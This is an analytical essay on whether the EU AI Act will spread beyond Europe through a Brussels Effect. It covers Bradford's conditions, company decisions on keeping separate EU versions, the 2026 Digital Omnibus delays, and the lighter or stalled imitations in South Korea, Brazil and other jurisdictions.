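# Skeptics of a Brussels Effect from the EU AI Act, and the Brussels Side-Effect critique

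## The Brussels Effect and the case for expecting it from the AI Act

The Brussels Effect is the European Union's power to set rules for world markets through the pull of its own market, without treaties or force. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named it in her 2012 article *The Brussels Effect*, which she later expanded into a book. The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. The EU chose binding rules, whereas most other regulators had kept to ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, as the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha points out in her *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*.

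European politicians hoped from early on that the EU's AI rules would spread beyond Europe. In 2019 Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel called for an AI counterpart to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which companies and governments far outside Europe had begun to follow. When the Council of the EU approved the Act in 2024, it announced that the law "can set a global standard". In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025), the political scientist Ben Crum quotes this phrase as typical of the mood.

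### How a European rule becomes a world rule

In *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of her original article, Bradford argued that the EU can set a global standard only if five conditions are all met.

1. Market size: foreign companies must lose more by leaving Europe than by adapting to its rules.
2. Regulatory capacity: the EU needs officials who can write workable rules and penalise companies that break them, or its large market gives it no leverage.
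3. Stringency: EU rules must be strict enough that compliance with them satisfies other countries' rules too, since otherwise a stricter regulator elsewhere sets the standard.
4. Inelastic targets: whatever the EU regulates must be unable to escape by moving, as European consumers are and investment capital is not.
5. Non-divisibility: a separate version for the EU must cost a company more than following EU rules everywhere.

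The first four conditions give the EU power only over what foreign companies do in Europe. EU rules spread further only if the fifth also holds, and Bradford, interviewed for *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), said that this condition matters most to the analysis. Sometimes the law prevents a company from treating Europe separately, as with mergers, because two global companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Sometimes the technology prevents it, as when a company cannot easily isolate the data it collects in Europe. Often two production lines cost more than one. Some companies also fear for their reputation if customers elsewhere learn that Europeans get better protection.

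Many products fail this test. Carmakers use different emission technology in different regions, and an employer that gives its European staff generous holidays doesn't have to give them to staff elsewhere. In such cases, companies follow EU rules within the EU but don't extend them to other markets.

Bradford calls the effect de facto when companies apply EU rules to what they sell outside the EU, though no law there requires it, and de jure when governments outside the EU pass laws modelled on EU law. In her original account, the de facto effect leads to the de jure one. An exporter that has paid to meet EU rules competes at home against firms that have not, so it lobbies its own government to impose similar rules on all of them. She later added simpler reasons for governments to copy EU rules: they are detailed, exist in many languages, and spare a country with few specialists the work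 of drafting its own.

The Act also has direct legal force outside the EU, which does not depend on anyone imitating it. Article 2, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* (2025), by the legal scholar Marco Almada, explains that the Act also covers foreign companies whose systems' output is used in the EU. A firm in Bangalore that ranks job applicants for an employer in Lyon therefore falls under the Act. Graham Greenleaf, a privacy scholar, counts this reach as one of four distinct "Brussels effects" in *EU AI Act*, but it is ordinary jurisdiction over business done in Europe. The argument over the AI Act is about whether the same firm would follow the Act's rules for a client in Mumbai, and whether the Indian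 parliament would pass a similar law.

### The data protection precedent

The GDPR has applied since 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data, including the right to have a company erase it and the right to move it to another service. The possible fines were large enough to get the attention of company boards. According to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, multinationals then usually found it more efficient to run one GDPR-style standard than to manage different privacy rules in different countries. Apple and Google are the usual examples. A 2019 Princeton thesis found that 58 percent of popular websites offered American users both the right to erasure and the right to move their data, though no federal law required it.

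Governments followed as well. California passed a privacy law inspired by the GDPR in 2018, and Brazil's came into force in 2020. Bradford's theory predicts the shift among American technology companies, which went from worrying about the cost of the GDPR to lobbying Congress for a similar law, according to the Cato Institute's *Brussels Effect*, a hostile review of her book.

Greenleaf argues that the most significant part of the GDPR's spread was the work of legislatures, and that market pressure on companies does not explain it. As Crum notes, countries wanted to keep personal data flowing to and from the EU, and meeting EU standards helped them do so. The AI Act offers foreign governments no comparable reward, so an argument from the GDPR to the AI Act has to rely more on the other channels.

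### What the AI Act requires

The Act uses the method of product-safety regulation, which requires a maker to show that a product meets technical requirements before it goes on the market. It applies this method to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, a combination that some critics consider the Act's central weakness. A company's obligations depend on the risk its system poses.

The AI Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. From 2 December 2026, amendments made in July 2026 also ban systems that generate non-consensual sexual material or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

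Much of the Act deals with high-risk AI systems, which are either used for a purpose the Act lists as risky, such as hiring or credit scoring, or serve as a safety part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Their providers must manage risks, check their data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the system so that a person can oversee it and step in. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure against attack. Before selling it, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this itself. A provider can make the assessment easier by following a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, because a system that meets the standard is presumed to comply. These duties do not apply yet, because the July amendments postponed them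 to December 2027 and, for regulated products, August 2028.

Lighter disclosure duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Chatbots must now make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI system, and deepfakes must be labelled, according to GRC Report's *Europe Starts Enforcing Key Provisions of the AI Act* (2026). Generated content must also carry a machine-readable marking. Systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

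The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can serve many tasks and be built into many products. Their providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not act on breaches for the first year, as Joana Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.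 The July amendments did not change the duties for general-purpose models, as *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, confirms. As of December 2026, general-purpose models are the only area where the Act's heavier demands both apply and can be enforced with fines.

### The forecast of 2022

The fullest case for expecting a Brussels Effect came two years before the Act became law. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, treated the question as a business decision in two steps. A company first decides whether to stay in the EU market. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the EU-compliant version elsewhere too, or to keep a second version for the rest of the world. It will sell one version everywhere when

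R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

where R₁ is what the EU-compliant version earns outside the EU and V₁ is the part of its compliance cost that grows with those sales. R₂ and V₂ are the same quantities for the second version. F is the fixed cost of making that second version comply with other countries' rules, and D is the cost of maintaining two versions side by side.

The fixed cost of complying with EU rules appears on neither side, because a company that stays in Europe has already paid it, whether or not it uses the compliant version elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected requirements such as risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity to spread more readily than others, because once a company has done the work, extending it to another country costs little. D matters just as much. It is high when compliance requires what they call early forking, a change so early in a system's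 development that the company would have to maintain two separate technology stacks.

They expected the effect above all from large American technology companies with high-risk systems, and much less from Chinese companies, which mostly operate only in China or already offer separate products abroad. Their forecast of what companies would do outside the EU, by type of system, was as follows.

| System or duty | Forecast by Siegmann and Anderljung | What it depends on |
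|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, machinery, toys | Likely | Whether the Act's requirements are new for these products |
| Hiring and worker management, including gig-work platforms | Plausible | Whether buyers see EU compliance as a mark of quality, and how regional the industry is |
| Remote biometric identification, legal software | Perhaps | Whether EU requirements become the gold standard |
| Credit scoring, education, infrastructure, policing | Unlikely | These markets are regional, or the user is a government |
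| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Whether compliance reaches back into the model's initial training |
| Disclosure duties | Likely for some, but weak | Whether customers value the disclosure, since a notice is cheap to remove |
| Prohibited uses | Mostly unlikely | A ban removes a product from Europe and leaves nothing to export |

"The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence" states its conclusions "tentatively" in its abstract. Its executive summary names legal software and some biometric systems among the most likely cases, but its table of conclusions rates them no higher than "perhaps". The paper analyzes the Commission's 2021 draft, which had no chapter on general-purpose models. It also assumes, as an acknowledged simplification, that a product that meets EU rules also meets every other jurisdiction's. By its figures, the EU made up at least 15 percent of the world AI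 market and high-risk systems made up 5 to 15 percent of the EU's share, so high-risk systems sold in the EU were roughly 1 or 2 percent of the world market.

They found the de jure effect even harder to judge. They thought imitation was most likely in countries that trade heavily with the EU, plausible in California and China, and much less likely by the US federal government. They gave little weight to Bradford's lobbying sequence, which they considered proven for only one EU regulation, an environmental management scheme. They took the influence of going first more seriously. If the EU wrote the first detailed account of what a responsible developer must do, others might adopt it even if they disagreed about which systems are risky.

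An optimist writing in late 2026 would probably start with general-purpose models rather than the high-risk list. A developer trains such a model once, at great expense, and sells access to it around the world. Where a duty affects how the model is trained, a separate European version could require a second training run. Where the duty is to document the model or assess its risks, the finished work describes the same model wherever it is sold, so the developer saves almost nothing by withholding that work from customers outside Europe. Few developers will want to leave the European market, and fines are set as a share of worldwide turnover. The argument requires only that some of the Act's duties change how companies build and test what they sell to everyone, and Siegmann and Anderljung forecast only this kind of partial diffusion.

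### Bradford's own expectation

Bradford cautiously shared this hope in her book *Digital Empires* (2023), where she wrote, "Artificial intelligence may well be the next frontier of the Brussels Effect". The book describes a contest between an American model of regulation that relies on markets, a Chinese one that serves the state and a European one based on rights. She thought the EU might also gain commercially if consumers came to prefer AI products that meet high standards. Crum, who quotes the passage, points out that Bradford was writing before the EU had settled the final text of the AI Act, and that the book never mentions ChatGPT or any other large language model.

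In August 2025, as the American government retreated from regulating AI, Bradford (2025) still saw an opening for Europe to take the lead and urged it not to give way "out of appeasement or misplaced fear". She was less optimistic when she spoke to Sogeti, a technology consultancy, after the Commission had proposed to loosen parts of the Act. "I think the high-water mark of Europe's regulatory leadership is behind us", she said, and blamed American pressure and Europe's doubts about its competitiveness. She said companies that once followed the strictest rule everywhere might now run separate versions for different regions, because the strictest rule "might earn them punishment elsewhere".

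That changes the forecast substantially but the theory very little. In 2021 she had already said that the effect could weaken if Europe became less willing to regulate or if companies could more easily split products by region. The risk of punishment is harder to reconcile with the theory, because her third condition assumes that other regulators will leave a company alone if it satisfies the strictest one. If the US penalises companies for complying with EU rules, offering a single worldwide version is no longer the safe choice.

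Some critics doubt that companies or governments outside Europe will follow the Act to any great extent. Almada and Anca Radu accept that parts of it will spread, but warn of a "Brussels Side-Effect", in which spreading the Act's rules can weaken the values behind them. Others object to exporting the rules at all and call it regulatory imperialism, because the EU uses its market power to impose them on countries that had no say in them.

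## Why companies may keep EU rules inside Europe

Critics who doubt that companies will apply the AI Act's rules outside Europe base most of their case on Bradford's non-divisibility condition. A company will keep a separate version for Europe when that costs less than extending EU compliance to its other markets. The cost of a separate version includes any value the product loses when the company splits it. Any extra amount that customers outside Europe would pay for a compliant product offsets the cost of extending compliance.

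### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a hiring software vendor maintains 200 models, each trained on one employer's past applications. Forty serve European clients and 160 serve clients elsewhere. Bringing one model up to the Act's standard costs €30,000 a year in data checks, testing and documentation. The vendor has to spend €1.2 million a year on its European models either way, so that sum doesn't affect whether it applies the standard to the other 160.

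A platform might rank candidates for recruiters worldwide with a single model that already meets the EU standard. Extending a few duties outside the EU, such as giving recruiters instructions, would still cost something, but a second, non-compliant model would cost far more. Both models would also rank candidates less well because each would be trained on data from fewer users.

| Yearly cost (all figures invented) | Vendor with 200 local models | Platform with one worldwide model |
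|---|---|---|
| Extending EU compliance to other markets | €4.8 million (160 models at €30,000) | €1 million |
| Keeping a separate EU version | €0.3 million (two sets of internal procedures) | €10 million (€8 million for a second model, €2 million in lost value) |
| Cheaper choice | Keep EU rules in Europe | Follow EU rules everywhere |

The vendor's models were already separate before the Act was drafted, so applying the same rules to all of them saves it nothing. It would extend compliance to its models for foreign clients only if those clients paid at least €28,125 more per model each year.

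Neither company has to make a single decision for the whole Act. Even within one product, a company can adopt the cheap duties everywhere and limit the expensive ones to Europe. If the vendor has already written logging software for its European models, switching it on for the other 160 might cost €500 each, or €80,000 in all. If maintaining a second code base without logging would cost €100,000, the vendor will keep logs everywhere. The platform might need to spend €12 million on staff to review its rankings outside Europe. It can avoid that expense by keeping the shared model and hiring reviewers only for Europe.

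### Engler's forecast by category

Alex Engler's 2022 analysis for the Brookings think tank, *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, applied this sort of reasoning to the draft Act. He expected a limited Brussels Effect, strong in some categories and nearly absent in others.

Engler was most confident that EU rules would spread beyond Europe for AI in products the EU already regulated, such as medical devices and industrial machinery. Manufacturers already put these products through a conformity assessment to sell them in Europe, and the Act adds requirements for the AI inside. He argued that a second production line, with its own testing and safety procedures, usually costs more than making everything to one specification. He also expected manufacturers that had adapted to the EU's rules to want their own governments to keep domestic law close to them.

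Even there, he doubted that the EU would set the rules alone. American makers of medical devices and Japanese makers of robotic arms have too much at stake in Europe to leave the details to others. They can influence the technical standards because the European bodies that write them work closely with international ones. Foreign governments were also becoming more interested in standards. A manufacturer in Osaka might therefore follow a European standard that Japanese engineers had helped to write. Such a standard would apply worldwide, but it would be a weaker example of the unilateral European power that the theory describes.

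Engler distinguished between platforms and local software when discussing AI in human services, such as hiring and education. LinkedIn, the professional network owned by Microsoft, recommends candidates using models that learn from users in many countries. LinkedIn can't easily separate out a European part of these models, so he expected changes to the models and their documentation to apply almost everywhere. He also expected Microsoft to resist any foreign law that conflicted with the Act, which would contribute to the de jure effect.

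A developer of custom hiring systems already builds separate models for different jobs and languages, and Engler thought it would probably follow the full set of rules only for the models used in the EU. It might keep logs everywhere, since the work is easy to reuse, but he thought it much less likely to clean data as carefully or pay for human oversight where no regulator would check.

Some products fall between these cases. A multinational with staff in the EU needs its personnel software to comply there. Engler did not claim to know whether the vendor would make the whole product compliant to spare its clients trouble, or charge more for European use.

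He did expect a visible worldwide effect from the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot. Adding a line of text to a website is easy, and few companies would build a separate chatbot for European visitors to avoid it. He was less certain about phone apps, because many companies already publish different apps for different countries. In either case, he thought the practical benefit would be small.

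This prediction depends on companies showing the same notices everywhere, even though limiting them to the EU would cost very little. Cookie banners are a useful comparison because websites can also show or hide them according to the visitor's location. Eight years after the GDPR began to apply, *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) examined 525 popular websites from several countries and found that 28 percent showed a banner everywhere, while many others showed one mainly to visitors in the EU. Visits from Germany and Spain also led to 50.5 percent fewer connections to tracking companies, on average, than visits from outside the EU.

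The comparison is imperfect because consent banners can reduce the advertising data a website collects, while a chatbot notice has little downside for the website. Engler may therefore still prove right about chatbots.

### Are AI products harder to split than they look?

Much of the EU's earlier success in digital regulation came from a few large companies whose services become more valuable as more people join and less valuable if the network is split. Crum argues that AI applications mostly lack these network effects. They work more like plug-ins, and a customer can replace one model with another without losing contact with anybody. Software developers and carmakers adapt the models to particular uses, and governments buy systems made to their own specifications. Crum expects a fragmented market in which suppliers can easily tailor products to each jurisdiction.

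Crum's argument conflates how easily customers can switch suppliers with how easily a supplier can maintain two versions of its own product. Switching affects competition between suppliers, but we cannot infer from it what a second version would cost. A model with no network effects may still be very expensive to train twice. His argument is stronger for companies that adapt models for customers, because they already do separate work for each market.

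Almada and Radu reply that companies may struggle to separate European products from others because many share the same underlying models. Few firms can afford to train the largest models, so most build on models or components that those firms supply. A small company can't order a European version of its supplier's model, and the supplier may find a second version too expensive to maintain. Requirements that affect the shared model would then reach products built on it, including low-risk products that the Act barely regulates. Almada and Radu accept that custom systems and those made for governments remain easy to separate, and that a company can go on selling a prohibited system wherever it is legal.

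The two positions are compatible because the Act gives different duties to different companies. For a hiring tool built on a large language model, the model's developer tests the model for large-scale risks, and the results apply in both Lyon and Mumbai because both use the same model. The company that sells the hiring tool has to check data relevant to hiring and arrange for human oversight, and it can do both for Lyon alone. A shared model therefore spreads the effect of the developer's duties abroad, but not the seller's. Since the seller's duties include most of what the Act requires for job applicants, the argument from shared models supports a narrower Brussels Effect than it first appears to.

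### The Code of Practice

General-purpose models are the best test of that reply. Their developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of these models, and its chapter on safety and security applies only to those with the most advanced ones. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

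On 1 August 2025, the Commission announced 26 early signatories to its code of practice for general-purpose AI (Kroet, 2025). Its list in September 2026 had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign, so xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security, has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign, and no big Chinese developer, such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, is on the list.

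Some companies signed the Code with little enthusiasm. According to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), Google warned of unintended consequences and xAI called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". Still, most of the leading American developers chose the Code over making their own case for compliance, which supports the view that they will not give up the European market.

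It is unclear whether the Code's signatories apply it worldwide. Companies can sign it to satisfy EU law without promising anything about products sold in Brazil or Japan. The Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024) forecast that large American companies would generally comply with the Act even when operating in the United States. No public audit of the signatories has confirmed this. Tests done before a worldwide release cover every market, but other measures are easier to confine to Europe. For example, a developer can give technical documentation only to European customers, switch off a feature by region, or release a model in the United States first.

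The Code also may not be the reason for everything its signatories do. A developer may test for dangerous capabilities because it worries about them, or because customers ask. A practice counts as a Brussels Effect only if the developer would have skipped it, at least outside Europe, without the EU's rules.

### Products that arrive late or not at all

A supplier can also treat Europe separately by delaying or withholding products there. In June 2024, Apple announced that it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its package of AI features, from EU users that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to open their systems to competitors. The following month, Meta said it would not release its next model that handles both images and text in the EU. Its main dispute was over the use of Europeans' posts as training data under the GDPR. Both companies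 went ahead in other markets.

The AI Act was not the deciding factor in either case, so they are poor evidence of any harm the Act itself does to Europe. They do show that a company can sell its product elsewhere while it negotiates with regulators or adapts the European version, instead of complying everywhere or leaving Europe for good. Apple Intelligence, for example, reached European iPhones in spring 2025. Delaying a European release also gives American suppliers some power over the EU, because European businesses that depend on their models have a reason to lobby for looser rules.

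It is uncertain how common such delays are. The FII Institute's *Politics Is Local but AI Is Everywhere* cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms in which 60 percent reported delayed access to the most advanced models. Nearly 60 percent of developers in the EU and the UK reported delays to their own launches, and a third had removed features to comply with rules. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, so a figure that combines the two can't isolate the Act's effect.

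The Brussels Times reports that, as political hostility grew, some American firms responded to EU digital laws by redesigning only the services they offered in Europe, whereas earlier they might have changed the whole business. The same article argues that the AI Act may have more influence outside Europe, because separate systems of AI governance could prove too complex and legally risky.

### Pressure from Washington and the Digital Omnibus

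The American government has objected to EU digital rules more openly since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. When the Commission confirmed the Code of Practice that August, the administration accused it of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Crum notes that the Commission began to consider a pause in the AI Act amid American objections to EU enforcement and fines, and similar demands from European companies and politicians.

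The Commission proposed its changes on 19 November 2025 in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The EU then separated out the AI part and hurried it through before the high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, while proposed changes to the GDPR and other laws were still under negotiation.

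Amendments to the AI Act delay the high-risk duties by sixteen months for listed uses, to 2 December 2027, and by a year for regulated products, to 2 August 2028. They also narrow the definition of a safety component, so that AI which only assists users or improves performance does not automatically count as high-risk. Machinery no longer has to meet the full set of high-risk rules directly, and the amendments leave its AI requirements to further legislation. Companies must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it. Some small and mid-sized firms get simpler paperwork.

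Bradford has blamed American pressure for part of Europe's retreat, but missing standards explain this delay better. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and late national arrangements for supervision and assessment. A legislature would be unlikely to cite American threats in a preamble even if they had played a part, so the official account needs outside support. The think tank CEPA provided some in mid-2025, when it described core standards as still in draft and reported that several member states had not appointed the authorities meant to enforce the Act. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, based on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, associations and civil society groups, also found serious practical hurdles.

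European politicians had their own reasons for wanting the AI Act's rules eased. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, the first EU leader to call for a pause, said the rules were "confusing" without common standards. A Czech deputy minister wanted to give companies more time. Spain's digital minister supported simplifying the rules but opposed abandoning them altogether.

The EU's choice of what to delay also suggests that placating Washington was not its main aim. The obvious concession would have been to delay the chapter on general-purpose models, which falls heavily on American developers. CEPA thought in 2025 that those duties would probably be delayed by one or two years along with the rest, but they began on time, and the Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office wider powers over some systems built on such models. The postponed high-risk duties depend on the missing standards,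 and would have burdened European software firms and device makers as well as American ones. American pressure may have made the Commission more willing to reopen the law, though nobody can measure that from outside. A delay to the high-risk rules was likely even without that pressure.

A hiring-software vendor based outside Europe does not yet have binding high-risk duties in the EU that it could extend to clients elsewhere. It can use the time before those duties apply to design its products so that European compliance is easy to add or leave out.

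### What companies have done so far

The most detailed evidence on AI developers comes from their privacy policies. For *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 74 successive versions of privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents from 11 providers in five countries, up to August 2025. They compared each policy with the previous version, sorted 3,463 sentence-level changes by subject, and compared them with a timeline of product launches and regulatory actions.

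There were clear signs of the GDPR's influence but almost none of the AI Act's. Five providers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, named a "data controller", the GDPR's term for whoever decides how to use personal data. Only Mistral, a French company, explicitly mentioned the AI Act, in a supplementary document about responsibilities under AI laws.

That is weaker evidence against the Act's influence than it looks, because the duties for general-purpose models began in the month data collection ended. Those duties also concern matters such as technical documentation and risk testing, which a developer would not normally describe in a privacy policy. Some providers had also started to replace the names of particular laws with phrases such as "applicable laws", so a law could influence a policy without being named in it.

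The study reveals more about how companies separate their obligations in Europe from those elsewhere. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe. xAI added a section for Europe to its policy after Ireland's data protection authority went to court in August 2024 over the use of Europeans' posts to train its model Grok, and later moved European rights into an addendum. Tao and colleagues caution that the timing of such changes does not prove what caused them. But these companies evidently can write separate terms for Europeans, even under the GDPR, the supposed example of how EU rules become global.

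The Thomson Reuters Foundation's study of the public disclosures of 2,973 companies worldwide is more favourable to the idea of a Brussels Effect. Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Euronews, July 2026) reports that 47 percent of the companies that cite the AI Act have their headquarters outside the EU. American firms are the largest national group among them. The foundation called the effect "not yet broad-based" but visible, and found it concentrated where companies have the strongest commercial reasons to follow the EU.

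The group is smaller than the percentages make it sound. Only 13 percent of the companies had a formal framework for governing AI, and 53 percent of those, or about 205 companies, cited the Act. Roughly 96 of the 205 are based outside the EU, which is about 3 percent of the whole sample.

The Act binds foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, although Euronews wrote that the foreign companies citing it have no legal obligation to follow it. These companies may simply be complying with the law, and the reported figures do not show whether they treat customers outside the EU the same way.

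Foreign companies that cite the Act outperform EU companies on basic practices such as having an AI strategy and board oversight. Across the whole sample, only 12.4 percent of companies require a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those have not worked out how. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than a quarter assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights. A board can adopt one AI strategy for the whole world at little extra cost, but human review costs money for every decision in every market.

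## Which governments have copied the Act, and the charge of regulatory imperialism

Even if companies follow the Act's rules only in Europe, other governments could spread those rules by passing similar laws. Few have done so. By late 2026, South Korea had a law in force that was much lighter than the Act, and Brazil's bill was still waiting in the lower house. In a survey of twenty jurisdictions, the closest imitation was a stalled bill in Chile.

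### Why the Act is hard to copy

The Act is 144 pages long, but its length is a smaller obstacle to copying it than the institutions it depends on. Almada (2025), in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, attributes the difficulty to how the EU regulates products. Harmonised standards and companies' own assessments are backed by national market surveillance authorities, which can demand information, order changes or take a product off the market. The EU could add AI to this system because it had already used the system for other goods for decades.

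If Ghana enacted the Act's high-risk chapter word for word, it would need a body to write the standards, or have to adopt European ones on which Ghanaian engineers had no vote. It would also need inspectors who can examine a hiring model's training data and an authority with the means to pursue a foreign supplier. Without such inspectors and such an authority, the law would change very little. Even the EU, with its long experience of regulating products, has had to postpone the high-risk duties.

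The Act also contains political bargains that other countries have no reason to repeat. EU member states gave the Union wide powers over the single market and narrower ones over fundamental rights, which helps explain why the Act treats AI as a product. A parliament with full power to legislate on rights could take a different approach. The Commission's expert group had recommended principles adapted to each sector. The rules on general-purpose models came out of a compromise with France and Germany, which wanted to protect their start-ups. Politicians drew up the risk categories without any particular method.

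In his March 2025 article, Almada calls obstacles of this kind "friction" because they slow the spread of the Act even if nobody opposes it. One example is a shortage of technical and legal experts. Another is that the Act may be less strict than some countries want, so complying with it would not satisfy their laws. He distinguishes friction from active resistance. Companies may lobby against EU-style rules they find too burdensome, and legislators may deliberately avoid the European model in the name of "digital sovereignty" or to stay close to another ally.

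The EU can reduce friction by training foreign regulators or paying for institutions. But this help does nothing to persuade a government that objects to following Europe, and might confirm its suspicions.

Ugo Pagallo, of the University of Turin, blames the Act's text for its lack of imitators. According to Anda Bologa's 2025 article for CEPA, he thinks the Act has a "patchwork effect" because it combines product-safety audits, tests for fundamental rights and voluntary codes in a single statute. Even EU lawyers find it hard to interpret, so a foreign regulator who wants a ready-made text will look elsewhere. This is a good reason not to copy the whole Act, but it can't be the main explanation for the lack of imitators, because the GDPR is also long and difficult, and dozens of countries borrowed from it. A government can also copy just one part of a complex law, such as the Act's sorting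 of AI systems by risk.

Bologa adds that the Act imposes costs up front, whereas the UK and Japan let firms release a system and monitor it afterwards. She overstates this by writing that start-ups must pay auditors before launch, since self-assessment will usually be enough. She also names Canada and Brazil as the only countries drafting similar frameworks, but Canada's bill had lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued. She reports that Norway is incorporating the Act, but Norway belongs to the single market through the European Economic Area, so its case is little evidence of what governments do when they are free to choose.

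### South Korea's lighter law

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect in January 2026. It resembles the EU Act in outline, with extra duties for a class of sensitive uses and for the most advanced models.

| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses | High-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring | "High-impact" systems, also including hiring and lending |
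| Most advanced models | Presumed to pose systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations of training compute, though the provider can contest this | Above 10²⁶ operations, and only if the model also passes a state-of-the-art test and a severity test |
| Checks before sale | Conformity assessment, usually by the provider and sometimes by an outside body | A risk review filed with the science ministry; outside certification is optional |
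| Outright bans | Yes, for example on social scoring | None |
| Maximum fine | 7 percent of worldwide turnover or €35 million for banned uses; 3 percent or €15 million for most other breaches | ₩30 million, about €21,000 |
| Duties for sensitive uses apply from | December 2027, or August 2028 for regulated products | January 2026 |

CEPA compares the Korean maximum fine with the EU's 7 percent, but that rate applies only to uses that the EU bans and Korea doesn't. The EU's 3 percent rate for breaches of the high-risk rules is a fairer comparison. At that rate, a company with a turnover of €1 billion could face a fine of €30 million, more than 1,400 times the Korean maximum. Korean officials can also order a company to fix a system, which probably matters more to a large firm than the fine.

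The thresholds for advanced models also differ. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the EU's presumption of systemic risk but outside the Korean class. Korea's threshold matches the one in California's 2025 law on frontier models, so Korean officials may not have used European law as their only guide.

Almada counts Korea as a case of influence without imitation, because its legislators sorted AI into risk tiers and used familiar tools of risk regulation. That seems right about the categories, but a Brussels Effect is supposed to spread strict rules abroad, and Korea left out most of what makes the EU's rules strict. Korea's duties for sensitive uses did begin almost two years before the EU's are due to.

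### Brazil's unfinished bill

Brazil has come closer to the European approach. Its Bill 2338/2023 divides AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk. Industry lobbying weakened some of the high-risk provisions before the Senate approved the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

In June 2026 the president of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies put off a vote on the country's AI bill because deputies were still working on the text and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). In July the vote was postponed until after the autumn elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*). The bill was still before the Chamber in early November, when Caldero (2026), in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, described a provision that would make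 AI developers pay rights holders.

That provision goes further than the AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting copyright. Almada points out that the bill also puts more weight on individual rights than the EU's product-safety approach does. If the bill passes in this form, a company that already complies with the Act will have to do more to comply in Brazil. Bradford's stringency condition would then fail in the large economy most often said to follow the EU.

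Brazil already regulates some uses of AI without the bill. In 2025, its National Council of Justice adopted binding rules for AI in the courts, including a duty to report serious incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours. Its electoral court issued rules on synthetic campaign material for the 2026 elections. Neither institution needed a general AI law because each was regulating an area it already controlled.

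### Twenty jurisdictions compared

The broadest evidence comes from Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They examined the EU and nineteen countries that host no frontier AI developer, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, South Korea and the UK. In June and July 2026 they searched laws, guidance, strategies and bills for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. When a completed search found nothing, they recorded that as a result. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

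They found 101 relevant instruments containing 382 provisions. Most jurisdictions (sixteen in one part of the paper, fifteen in another) address at least three of the four subjects. Only 85 provisions are binding, including 26 in the EU and 18 in Brazil. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own, although two of these, France and Germany, are bound by EU law.

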